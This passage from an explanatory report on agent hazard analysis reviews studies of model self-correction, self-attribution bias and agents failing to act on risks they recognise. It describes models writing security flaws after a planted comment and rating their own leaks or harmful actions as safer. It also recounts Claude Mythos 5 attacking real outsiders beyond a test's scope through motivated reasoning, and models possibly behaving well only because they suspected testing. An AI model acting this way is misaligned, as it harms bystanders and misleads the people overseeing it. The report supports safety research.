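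The method also raised success on a package-delivery puzzle from 60.7 to 93.2 per cent. Two other models improved on Blocksworld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0 to 89.5 per cent and GPT-4o from 42.8 to 64.2 per cent. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, improved a little on deliveries and not at all on Blocksworld.

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the review prompt one after another and tested each version on 1,000 slightly harder Blocksworld problems.

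| Contents of the review prompt | First attempt | After up to ten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, the three steps, and an instruction to verify every action | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| The same without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Only the instruction to verify every action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Only a general instruction to reason through the plan | 56.1% | 57.5% |

With the general instruction, the gain almost disappeared. The difference in instructions is probably the main reason the two sets of results differ, since Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the rules but did not tell it how to review the plan. Other differences also favoured the later study, which used newer models, put 16 worked examples in its planning prompt, compared with one in the 2023 test, and left out Game of 24 and graph colouring. But both studies included a version of Mystery Blocksworld, on which GPT-4 fell from 4 per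 cent to zero and Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 22.3 to 35.2 per cent.

Wrongly approved plans remained the most common error. Requiring two reviews to agree raised success on the harder problems from 79.7 to 84.5 per cent, and five votes added almost nothing more. A developer could easily copy this rule by letting a plan proceed only if two separate reviews pass it.

Models have since become much better planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 hard planning tasks, while the best conventional planning program solved 234 and GPT-3.5 solved none. GPT-4's low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well current models can plan. Corrêa and colleagues still used VAL to check every plan.

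### Noticing an error and correcting it

A model may notice that something is wrong but be unable to fix it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to answer questions and then reconsider. On a multiple-choice mathematics test, the five main models revised wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could detect their errors to some extent, but their accuracy barely changed. The human participants, who were not experts, improved from 83 to 88 per cent.

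The researchers also tried telling the models whether each answer was right, without revealing the correct one. When told an answer was wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the right one 37 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 405B did so 17 per cent of the time. Guessing among the three remaining options would have succeeded 33 per cent of the time. The feedback helped most consistently by stopping models from abandoning correct answers.

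The models did worse when rating film reviews from 1 to 10, a task with no clear right answer. They were hardly more likely to revise an inaccurate rating than an accurate one, and reconsidering made all five models less accurate. The prompt invited disagreement, and a more neutral prompt reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't eliminate it. Rating a hazard's severity from 1 to 10 is a similar judgement, so asking an agent to reconsider its ratings is unlikely to improve them.

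Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about an answer by rereading its own work, because doing so adds no information. The Blocksworld results show that this argument doesn't apply when the rules and starting position determine whether a plan is valid, since a model that works through them carefully can discover something it had overlooked. But a model can't determine from the storage plan whether the finance team needs a volume.

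Coding falls between these cases, since much of the evidence needed to check a fix is in the files. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models write fixes for 100 software problems. A separate session of the same model then examined each fix and estimated the chance that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73 per cent, but only 35 per cent of its fixes worked. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 61 per cent, and 27 per cent of its fixes worked.

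Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped. Across the three models, the share of failed fixes that it rated at least 70 per cent likely to work fell from 72 to 45 per cent. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line change an 85 per cent chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that later code would drop the new data before anyone saw it, and gave the change a 25 per cent chance.

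Hazard analysis also tells a model to look for problems, which should help in the same way. But some of the improvement came only from general pessimism. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad fixes, so it got no better at telling them apart. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude seemed to get better at this, but the sample was too small to be sure.

Training can improve self-review more substantially. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to write mathematical proofs tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then rewarded the model for assessing its proofs accurately as well as for writing good ones. The trained model usually identified the real problems in proofs it could not complete, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. *Learning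 to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models become much better at checking their own solutions after such training.

Shao and colleagues could do this because mathematicians had graded proofs to train the verifier. A developer could collect expert grades for hazard worksheets too, but experts miss some hazards, and a model trained on their grades might also learn to miss them.

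### What imagined outcomes add

Much of hazard analysis is imagining what an action would do. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, studied whether this tells an agent anything new. They used ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it in the coffee machine. At each of 1,590 decision points, a model wrote a note for each of four possible actions, predicting what it would see afterward. The same model then rated every action with its note attached, and the researchers compared its choice with the best available move.

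To find out which part of a note mattered, they swapped the notes and kept everything else the same. One replacement was a placebo, generic text of the same length. Another was the true result, which they obtained by replaying the game and carrying out the action.

| Note attached to each action | Best move chosen, Llama 3.1 8B | Best move chosen, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% |
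| Generic text | 66.5% | 85.2% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% |
| The model's predictions, shuffled among the actions | 62.5% | 78.2% |
| True result, with success and failure swapped | 57.9% | 77.8% |
| True result | 78.7% | 93.8% |

The models' own predictions helped them no more than the placebo did. The models were using the notes, because misleading notes made their choices worse and true ones made them better. But the predictions added almost nothing useful that wasn't already reflected in their choices. Llama predicted success for 86 per cent of the impossible actions. Qwen was far more accurate, but it mostly predicted failure for actions it would have ranked last anyway.

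Telling the models to check each action's preconditions before predicting also made little difference, although a similar instruction had worked well in Blocksworld. When the researchers used the true outcome to correct only the predictions about whether an action was possible, all three models improved.

Imagining outcomes raised Qwen's success rate over 134 whole games from 81.3 to 90.3 per cent, about as high as with true outcomes (88.8 per cent). But when Qwen went somewhere because it had imagined the target object there, the object was present only 32 per cent of the time. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place, without predicting anything, raised success to 87.3 per cent, two thirds of the full gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the notes helped mainly by restating what the agent already knew or believed when it had to choose. Without the notes, Qwen often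 searched the same shelves twice.

The two-thirds figure comes from one model in one game. Imagined outcomes added 6.0 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B, the only other model tested on whole games. The reminders added only 1.5 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. None of the three models was among the strongest of late 2026.

If the result carries over, a worksheet could help an agent during a long task. For example, the agent may have read an hour earlier that a finance machine had attached one of the volumes in March. Filling in a row about that volume might remind the agent of this when it is deciding what to delete. If the agent never saw the record, the row would contain only a guess.

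### No exact checker for hazards

A Blocksworld plan is valid if every action obeys the rules and the blocks end up in the right places. VAL can certify this because the rules cover everything that matters in the puzzle. It could check the storage plan too, and would probably find it valid, because AWS allows customers to delete unattached volumes and deleting them lowers the bill. Someone could add the rule "delete a volume only if nobody needs it", but would then have to give VAL a list of the volumes people need.

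A list of hazards is even harder to certify. Primatech says that all the standard methods for chemical plants depend on brainstorming and on subjective judgement about which events are credible. That judgement is limited by people's experience, and Primatech (2003) warns that teams tend to dismiss accidents unlike any they have been through. Leveson and Thomas mention comparisons in which analysts weren't told that an accident had already happened, and in some of these only STPA found the cause. Leveson and Thomas developed and promote STPA, so they aren't neutral, but analysts using other methods could not have told from their finished lists that the cause was missing.

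The puzzle results therefore apply to only part of a hazard analysis. A model can use the step-by-step method to check whether the plan deletes a volume before its owner has replied, because the plan states the order of its steps, but it can't use the method to find an owner the plan never mentions.

### Turning rows into checks against the world

The agent can settle some rows of its worksheet by looking at the world instead of reasoning further.

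| Question | Check | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly would step 3 delete? | Dry run: list the selected volumes and snapshots without deleting anything | Whether 30 idle days is a sensible limit |
| Does anyone still need this volume? | Look up its recorded owner and past attachments, then ask the owner | Whom to ask if no owner is recorded |
| Could the snapshot replace the volume? | Restore it to a spare volume and open the accounts | How long to keep the snapshot |
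| How bad would losing the accounts be? | Ask the finance team what depends on them | Whether the saving is worth the remaining risk |
| Has the worksheet left out a hazard? | No check can settle this | Whether to search further or proceed |

A dry run would expose two of the deviations in the HAZOP table: deleting volumes in every region and working in the wrong account. It wouldn't save the finance team's accounts, because the rule selects their volume and the agent would see the result it expected. Some dry-run commands reveal even less because they only test whether the user has permission to run the real command.

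Before each check, the agent should write down what it would expect to see if its belief were false. If somebody is using a volume that the agent believes is idle, the attachment records should show it, but the dry run looks the same either way. The cool flange misled the operators at Equilon because it would have been cool whether or not their belief was true.

A command can run successfully without having the intended effect, so the agent must also check the result. *As Expected?* (2026) describes a method in which an agent states the effect it expects from an action, then compares it with what it observes. For example, a restore command may finish normally but produce a volume with no readable accounts, so the agent has to open the files.

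Agents don't always use such evidence well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of a game or simulated room where they could try out actions safely, which is the best possible dry run. GPT-5 used the copy in only about a fifth of its attempts, and most of the models did slightly worse with access to it than without. Forcing them to try every action in the copy first lowered success further. The models often misread the results or kept replanning without making progress. They also used trials to confirm a single guess, which could entrench a wrong guess. Qian and colleagues suggest testing several possibilities and comparing the results.

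A developer can have software run some of these checks instead of the agent. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a planning model writes a test for each step in advance. These tests generally let fewer failed steps through than an ordinary model review did, but they sometimes rejected good work. For the storage plan, a test that requires written approval from every owner would protect the accounts but also block the deletion of disks whose owners left the company years ago.

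Tests can only find failures that somebody thought to test for. *VReAct* (2026) discusses a design in which a reviewing model may consider only questions for which fixed checks supply the evidence. Such a reviewer can't detect a failure that the checks don't cover. For example, if the worksheet has no row about ownership, nobody will run the ownership query.

The formula for the chance that a plan ends up safer can include checks against the world. In its last version, a hazard that the agent missed because of a false premise stayed missed. Let *w* be the chance that a check against the world exposes the false premise and the hazard behind it:

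*a* × [*ph* + *p*(1 − *h*) × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*]

With *p*, *h* and *a* at 0.9, *c* at 0.5 and *w* at zero, the result is 0.77, as before. Raising *w* to 0.5 brings it to 0.81, the same as perfect self-review with no checks against the world. Self-review matters more if the agent's first search is weaker. With *h* at 0.6, perfect self-review would raise the result from 0.65 to 0.81, while setting *w* to 0.5 would raise it only to 0.69. None of these experiments measures *c* for hazard lists. With five reviews and a vote, Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved about 95 per cent of the possible gain on Blocksworld, but the prompt contained all the rules of that puzzle.

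## How authorship changes a model's judgement of risk

An agent usually reviews its plan in the same conversation where it wrote it. The developer only has to add a follow-up question, and the review takes less computation because the software can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. But the model then sees the plan as its own earlier message. In several experiments, researchers kept the text under review the same and changed only where it appeared, and this often changed the model's verdict.

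### One action, rated in three places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate actions in three arrangements. (A turn is one message in a conversation, from either the user or the model.)

- **Same turn:** the model produces an action and rates it in a single reply.
- **Following turn:** the action stands in the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
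- **Fresh context:** the user presents the action in a new session and asks for a rating.

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct in the first two arrangements than in a fresh context. The researchers tested for it in four main tasks.

| Task | What the model rated |
|---|---|
| Code correctness | A fix for a real software problem |
| Code risk | A fix with a security flaw, which the model wrote after reading a planted comment that encouraged it |
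| Computer use | Actions in 200 prepared situations, half of them involving scam emails |
| Office email | An assistant's leak of confidential documents while under threat of replacement |

The ten models in the ranking were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. All of them showed the bias, though not every model showed it on every task.

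The harm is clearest for code correctness, because software tests show which fixes work. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working fixes from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

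When GPT-5 rated its own fixes, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a following turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This means that when comparing a working fix with a failing one, it ranked them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a fresh context, and 8% to 11% of the time when the conversation showed the fix as its own work. Showing the fix this way raised the ratings of failing fixes more than those of working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart.

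In the code-risk task, the researchers kept only the fixes in which the model had obeyed the planted comment and written a security flaw, so every approval meant that a model had missed a flaw. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a fix when it was presented as the model's own work.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20 per cent less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

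An FMEA requires much the same kind of ratings as these tasks, although none of the tasks was a hazard worksheet. In the storage plan, the row for deleting the only copy of the accounts had an RPN of 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. If the bias lowered each rating by one point, the RPN would be 8 × 2 × 7 = 112, and the row might fall below the threshold for action.

### What sets off the bias

Telling a model who wrote a text has little effect on its ratings. In a fresh context, Khullar and colleagues labelled the same insecure fixes as the model's own, as another model's, or not at all, and each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Ratings shifted much more when the fix appeared in the conversation as something the model had just produced. A developer who moves a plan to a new session therefore probably gains little by disguising its author.

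The researchers also varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating code risk, and found no consistent change in the bias. The bias sometimes weakened after longer reasoning, perhaps because the conversation then looked less like the one in which the model had produced the action.

Testing can easily miss this bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and following-turn formats. The simplest test to build for a self-reviewing agent uses stored actions that the agent did not produce. The reviewer would look almost perfect on such a test, and the developer might then choose an approval threshold that lets through many more bad actions once the agent judges its own. The prepared computer-use situations were an exception, since models rated some of those actions more leniently even though they had not produced them.

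The experiments used short, simple exchanges, so the size of the bias after hours of agent work is unknown. Its cause is also partly unknown. In the comments on the researchers' online summary, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*, a reader asked how much of the effect came from the same text appearing twice in the conversation.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models released after GPT-5. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which tested whether its models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, a digest of those results, reports a difference of under 0.2 points out of 10 for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and a larger one for the older Haiku 4.5. This is encouraging, but telling models who wrote something also had little effect on the older models in Khullar and colleagues' study. Anthropic's test doesn't show how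 the newer models rate an action they have just taken.

### The self-correction blind spot

A reviewer can be lenient about a fault or fail to respond to it at all. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) studied the second problem by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then letting the model continue. In the simplest example, the error is giving 3 as the sum of 1 and 1. A model that corrects the user but not itself has the necessary knowledge and isn't using it.

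Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made. The blind spot is the proportion of a model's success that disappears when the error is its own:

blind spot = 1 − (success after its own error ÷ success after the user's error)

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a user's error but only 28.4 per cent of the time after its own has a blind spot of 64.5 per cent. The average blind spot for 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before answering was also 64.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

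Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct many of these mistakes once prompted to look again. Models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's.

This seems to conflict with the finding that extra reasoning doesn't remove self-attribution bias, but the difference may come from the tasks. A reasoning model can redo a sum and notice a mismatch, but it has no similar calculation to check when it decides whether to rate the risk of an insecure fix as 3 or 8.

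The 64.5 per cent figure also comes from errors that Tsui planted, so it doesn't measure how often models overlook mistakes they make naturally. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent, so changing the apparent author was enough to expose only that share. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, whoever seemed to have made them.

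### Why models pass over their own statements

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary collections of example answers consist mostly of polished text, and at least half of the examples contain no word that marks a change of mind, such as "Wait" or "Hmm". Collections produced by reasoning models contain many such words. Further training on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced the blind spot of Llama 3.1 8B by 76 per cent. The model improved on mathematical errors even though most of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so it had probably learned a habit rather than new facts.

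Tsui also found a pattern in two small models' internal activity that depended on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's reply. Shifting the activity towards the "user" pattern made the models correct more of their own errors, with no change to the text. "Wait" barely affected this pattern, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied errors in an agent's written reasoning, such as the claim that 5 × 16 is 96. They told the agent to audit its reasoning and name any mistake. In some runs, they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, repeating the claim in at least one of these forms significantly raised the share of runs in which the agent explicitly rejected it, by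 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim inside the agent's own reasoning barely helped.

General warnings worked much less well than moving the false claim to the memory. With the ordinary audit instruction, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim in 16.7 per cent of runs. Telling the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered this to 3.3 per cent, and the best of three such warnings raised it only to 23.3 per cent. Moving the claim to the memory raised it to 70 per cent. Adding "be sceptical of your own plan" to an agent's instructions may therefore make little difference.

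The agents' final answers hardly changed, because they often worked out the right number without mentioning the wrong one. Leaving an error unmentioned may be harmless in a sum, but a false statement that nobody strikes out of a worksheet can mislead a person who reads it, or the agent itself when it returns to the worksheet later. The result is also limited because the researchers chose tasks on which the agents had already failed to correct themselves, and knew which claim to move. An agent reviewing the storage plan doesn't know in advance that "unattached means unused" is the sentence to doubt.

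### Commitment in people, and a taste for one's own style

People also judge a course of action more kindly once they have chosen it. One form of this is commitment bias, in which people put more into a failing project because they started it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested for something similar in models. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave it advice and let it answer again. The model changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when its first choice was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden.

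A model stays committed to its first choice only while the record of that choice remains in the conversation, so starting a fresh context is an easy remedy. This wouldn't work with people, who remember what they decided. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave opposing advice too much weight. A user who asks "are you sure?" might therefore lead an agent to drop a sound safeguard, so a changed answer isn't evidence that the review has worked.

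Self-attribution bias differs from a model's preference for its own style. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reports that GPT-4 and two weaker models could tell their own summaries from those written by people or other models, and tended to score their own higher. The summaries differed, so a model might have preferred its own wording or might have written the better summary. Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same text, which rules out both explanations. In a fresh context, the models they tested also rated their own fixes about as strictly as other models' fixes.

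Models can also favour whatever they associate with their assigned identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers convinced one model that it was another, its preference shifted to the assigned identity. The model showed this preference even when evaluating proposals for security software. Starting a new session might not remove either preference, because the plan's wording stays the same and the model may be given the same name.

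### What a fresh context repairs

For a reviewer that rates or approves actions, Khullar and colleagues' remedy is to copy the action into a new session and ask for the judgement there. The evidence for this remedy is weaker when the reviewer has to find specific faults. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and compared four kinds of review by the same model.

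| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| A second time, in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| In a fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| In a fresh session, with the text alone | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

The fresh review of the text alone did significantly better than a second same-session review, but not significantly better than a single one. Song left out one run of same-session reviews because the records could not be verified, and including it would have made the difference from a single review significant too. All four kinds of review missed more than 70 per cent of the planted errors. The fresh reviews were in English and the same-session reviews in Korean, the language of the texts, and this difference may have affected the scores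 in either direction.

The design may have hidden part of the benefit, because separate sessions planted the errors after the original session had written the text. The same-session reviewer was therefore looking for faults it had not produced, and Khullar and colleagues found that the bias is usually much weaker in such cases. Models may also differ in how much they gain from reviewing their own work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports opposite outcomes when Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed their own drafts, and suggests that the two do different amounts of checking while they write.

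A new session doesn't give the model new knowledge. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured what share of the errors found by either of two reviews were found by both. The share was 59.9 per cent for a fresh review and a same-session review, and 52.2 per cent for two fresh reviews, so changing the session had not noticeably changed which errors the model could detect. Two fresh reviews together found 64 of the 150 planted errors, while replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the total to 85.

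For the storage plan, a fresh session might restore the severity score to 9 and make the reviewer more willing to challenge the claim that "these volumes are unused", since it would no longer see the claim as its own. The benefit depends on what the developer copies into the new session. That has to include the original request as well as the plan, because without the request the reviewer can't see that nobody authorised deleting backups. Song's fresh reviewer scored lower when it also had the request, but the difference wasn't significant, and those reviews didn't concern permission.

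The new session should not be given the first session's assurances. When Chen and colleagues placed a false claim in an agent's memory, Qwen2.5-72B adopted it in 3.3 per cent of runs, but in 70 per cent when it was instructed to treat the memory as true and not to verify it. A handover note such as "volumes confirmed unused, no need to recheck" could undo the benefit of the new session in the same way. The raw attachment records are more useful, because they might show that a finance machine uses one of the disks every quarter. Without them, the new session has only "unattached for 30 days" as evidence, and the same model may well draw the same conclusion from it.

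## Whether agents act on the hazards they recognise

An agent can write a correct worksheet and still delete the accounts. The examples so far use a guess of 0.9 for *a*, the chance that the agent changes the plan once a hazard is on the list. Experiments with agents suggest that *a* can be much lower.

### Three tests from the same 328 episodes

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, compared what models know about risks with what they do. They used ToolEmu, a collection of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools, so risky actions do no real damage. They ran several agents on the tasks, had a model pick out the runs that contained a risky action, and removed duplicates and unsuitable cases both automatically and by hand. They then built three tests from each of the remaining 328 episodes.

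- **Knowledge:** the model reads a short, general description of the situation and the action. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The model passes if it answers "yes" when asked whether this is risky.
- **Identification:** the model reads the detailed record of the same episode, with the user's request, the agent's commands and the tools' output. Again, "yes" is a pass.
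- **Execution:** the model takes over as the agent just before the risky action. Another model rates the safety of what it does next from 0 to 3, and only a 3 is a pass.

| Test | Average pass rate | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 99.3% | 98.5–99.7% |
| Identification | 78.2% | 60.4–88.4% |
| Execution | 13.3% | 4.9–25.6% |

The models acted safely in at most about 17 per cent of the episodes they recognised as risky (13.3 ÷ 78.2). This upper limit assumes that every safe run came from one of those episodes.

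The scoring probably exaggerates the gap. Every episode was risky, so the first two tests can't measure false alarms, and a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks on them. The pass mark for execution was strict. The episodes also came from runs in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 13.3 per cent figure doesn't measure how often agents act safely in general.

Asking a model "is this risky?" reminds it to think about risk, and an agent busy clearing a disk gets no such reminder. This difference between the tests also helps to explain the result. A hazard analysis would give the agent that reminder while it works, which is a reason to expect it to help.

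The models date from June 2023 (a version of GPT-4) to January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1), so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. Among those tested, the more capable models were no better at acting safely on the risks they recognised. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, recognised 88.4 per cent of the risks but acted safely in 15.6 per cent of the episodes.

### Reminders and a verifier

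Tang and colleagues then tried two remedies on eight of the models. The simpler one, adding safety guidelines to the agent's instructions, raised the average pass rate on the execution test from 14 to 45 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most, reaching 69.2 per cent, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 16.5 per cent.

The second remedy was a verifier, a separate prompt in which the same model checks each proposed action before it runs. If the verifier flags a problem, the agent proposes a different action. Because the models recognised risks more easily in general descriptions than in detailed records, the model first rewrote the record as a general description. In an example about sharing financial data, the verifier flagged the date range when it lacked this description, but when it had the description it flagged that the agent was sending sensitive information without the user's consent.

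With the verifier and the descriptions, the average pass rate rose to 69 per cent. Most of the gain came from the first round of criticism, at least for GPT-4o-mini, the model on which the researchers varied the number of rounds. Helpfulness fell only slightly compared with the safety guidelines alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, for example, went from 1.52 to 1.45 out of 3.

An agent could copy the rewriting step with little effort. Before step 3 of the storage plan, it would write something like "the agent is about to destroy data and its backups without asking the owners", which is harder to ignore than a list of forty volume numbers. But about three in ten of the runs still failed with the verifier in place, and those models were reviewing only a single next action, where the danger was immediate.

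### Claude Mythos 5 in replay

More recent evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

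During the run, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it may have acted on a false premise, like those behind the database deletions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* by replaying the run with better information.

When an agent's conversation gets too long, the model condenses it into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before a decisive step in the attack and replaced wording that wrongly described people as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person or that the internet was real. From each version, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model imitating its tools, and separately asked it about the maintainer and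 the scope of the test. They ran 225 continuations for each of ten models, 25 at each of nine levels of added information.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that continuing the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued or prepared the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 did so in three of 25 runs.

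The summary resembles a hazard worksheet that the agent carries with it. The 16 statements correspond to the columns for causes and consequences, and the prohibition to the column for actions. On this reading, recording the facts made no difference to what Mythos 5 did, but recording a decision cut the attacks from 100 to 12 per cent. The prohibition might work better in the model's main instructions, where operators would normally put it, but 12 per cent is far too high for an irreversible action.

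In the runs where they attacked, models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in their written reasoning between 11 and 57 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 claimed that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project belonged to an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that because the exercise had to be solvable, this route must be part of it, which assumes the conclusion.

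Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the belief that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the job, but this is a hypothesis because they had no access to details of the training. In four earlier incidents, the false belief had a simpler origin. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration error.

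A false premise is worse for hazard analysis when the agent has a motive to believe it. Believing that unattached volumes are unused helps an agent finish the storage job, so the agent may keep finding support for that belief even after reading a record that contradicts it.

### How newer models compare

Mythos 5 was the extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behaviour was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and slight or absent for the others.

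The institute also built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with different details and a defined target. It measured how often a model attempted to attack somebody outside the task.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
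| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column shows that the zeros have different causes. Opus 5.5 held back because it judged the attack wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might go ahead.

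Anthropic's later models clearly did better, but the cause is in dispute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training as a possible cause, while the institute can't rule out that the models were careful because they knew they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, since it stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tools' output was fabricated.

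All these tests use hacking exercises, where the assignment is to attack something, so they don't give a rate for office work such as clearing out disks. They do show that a model's answer to "would this cause harm?" is poor evidence of what the same model will do soon afterwards.

### Permission to quit

An agent that recognises a hazard may have no obvious way to act on it if its instructions describe only how to complete the task. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave agents the option to quit. They tested 12 models on the 144 ToolEmu tasks, whose instructions are harmless but omit important information. One prompt only mentioned that the agent could quit. Another required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences, or lacked the information or knowledge to act safely.

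Offering the option alone raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. The stricter instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. These are averages, and models differed widely.

| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
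| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 8% |

Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on average because the average includes open-weight models that rarely quit and became slightly more helpful. For the six proprietary models, helpfulness fell by about 0.10, which is still a good trade for a 0.64 rise in safety.
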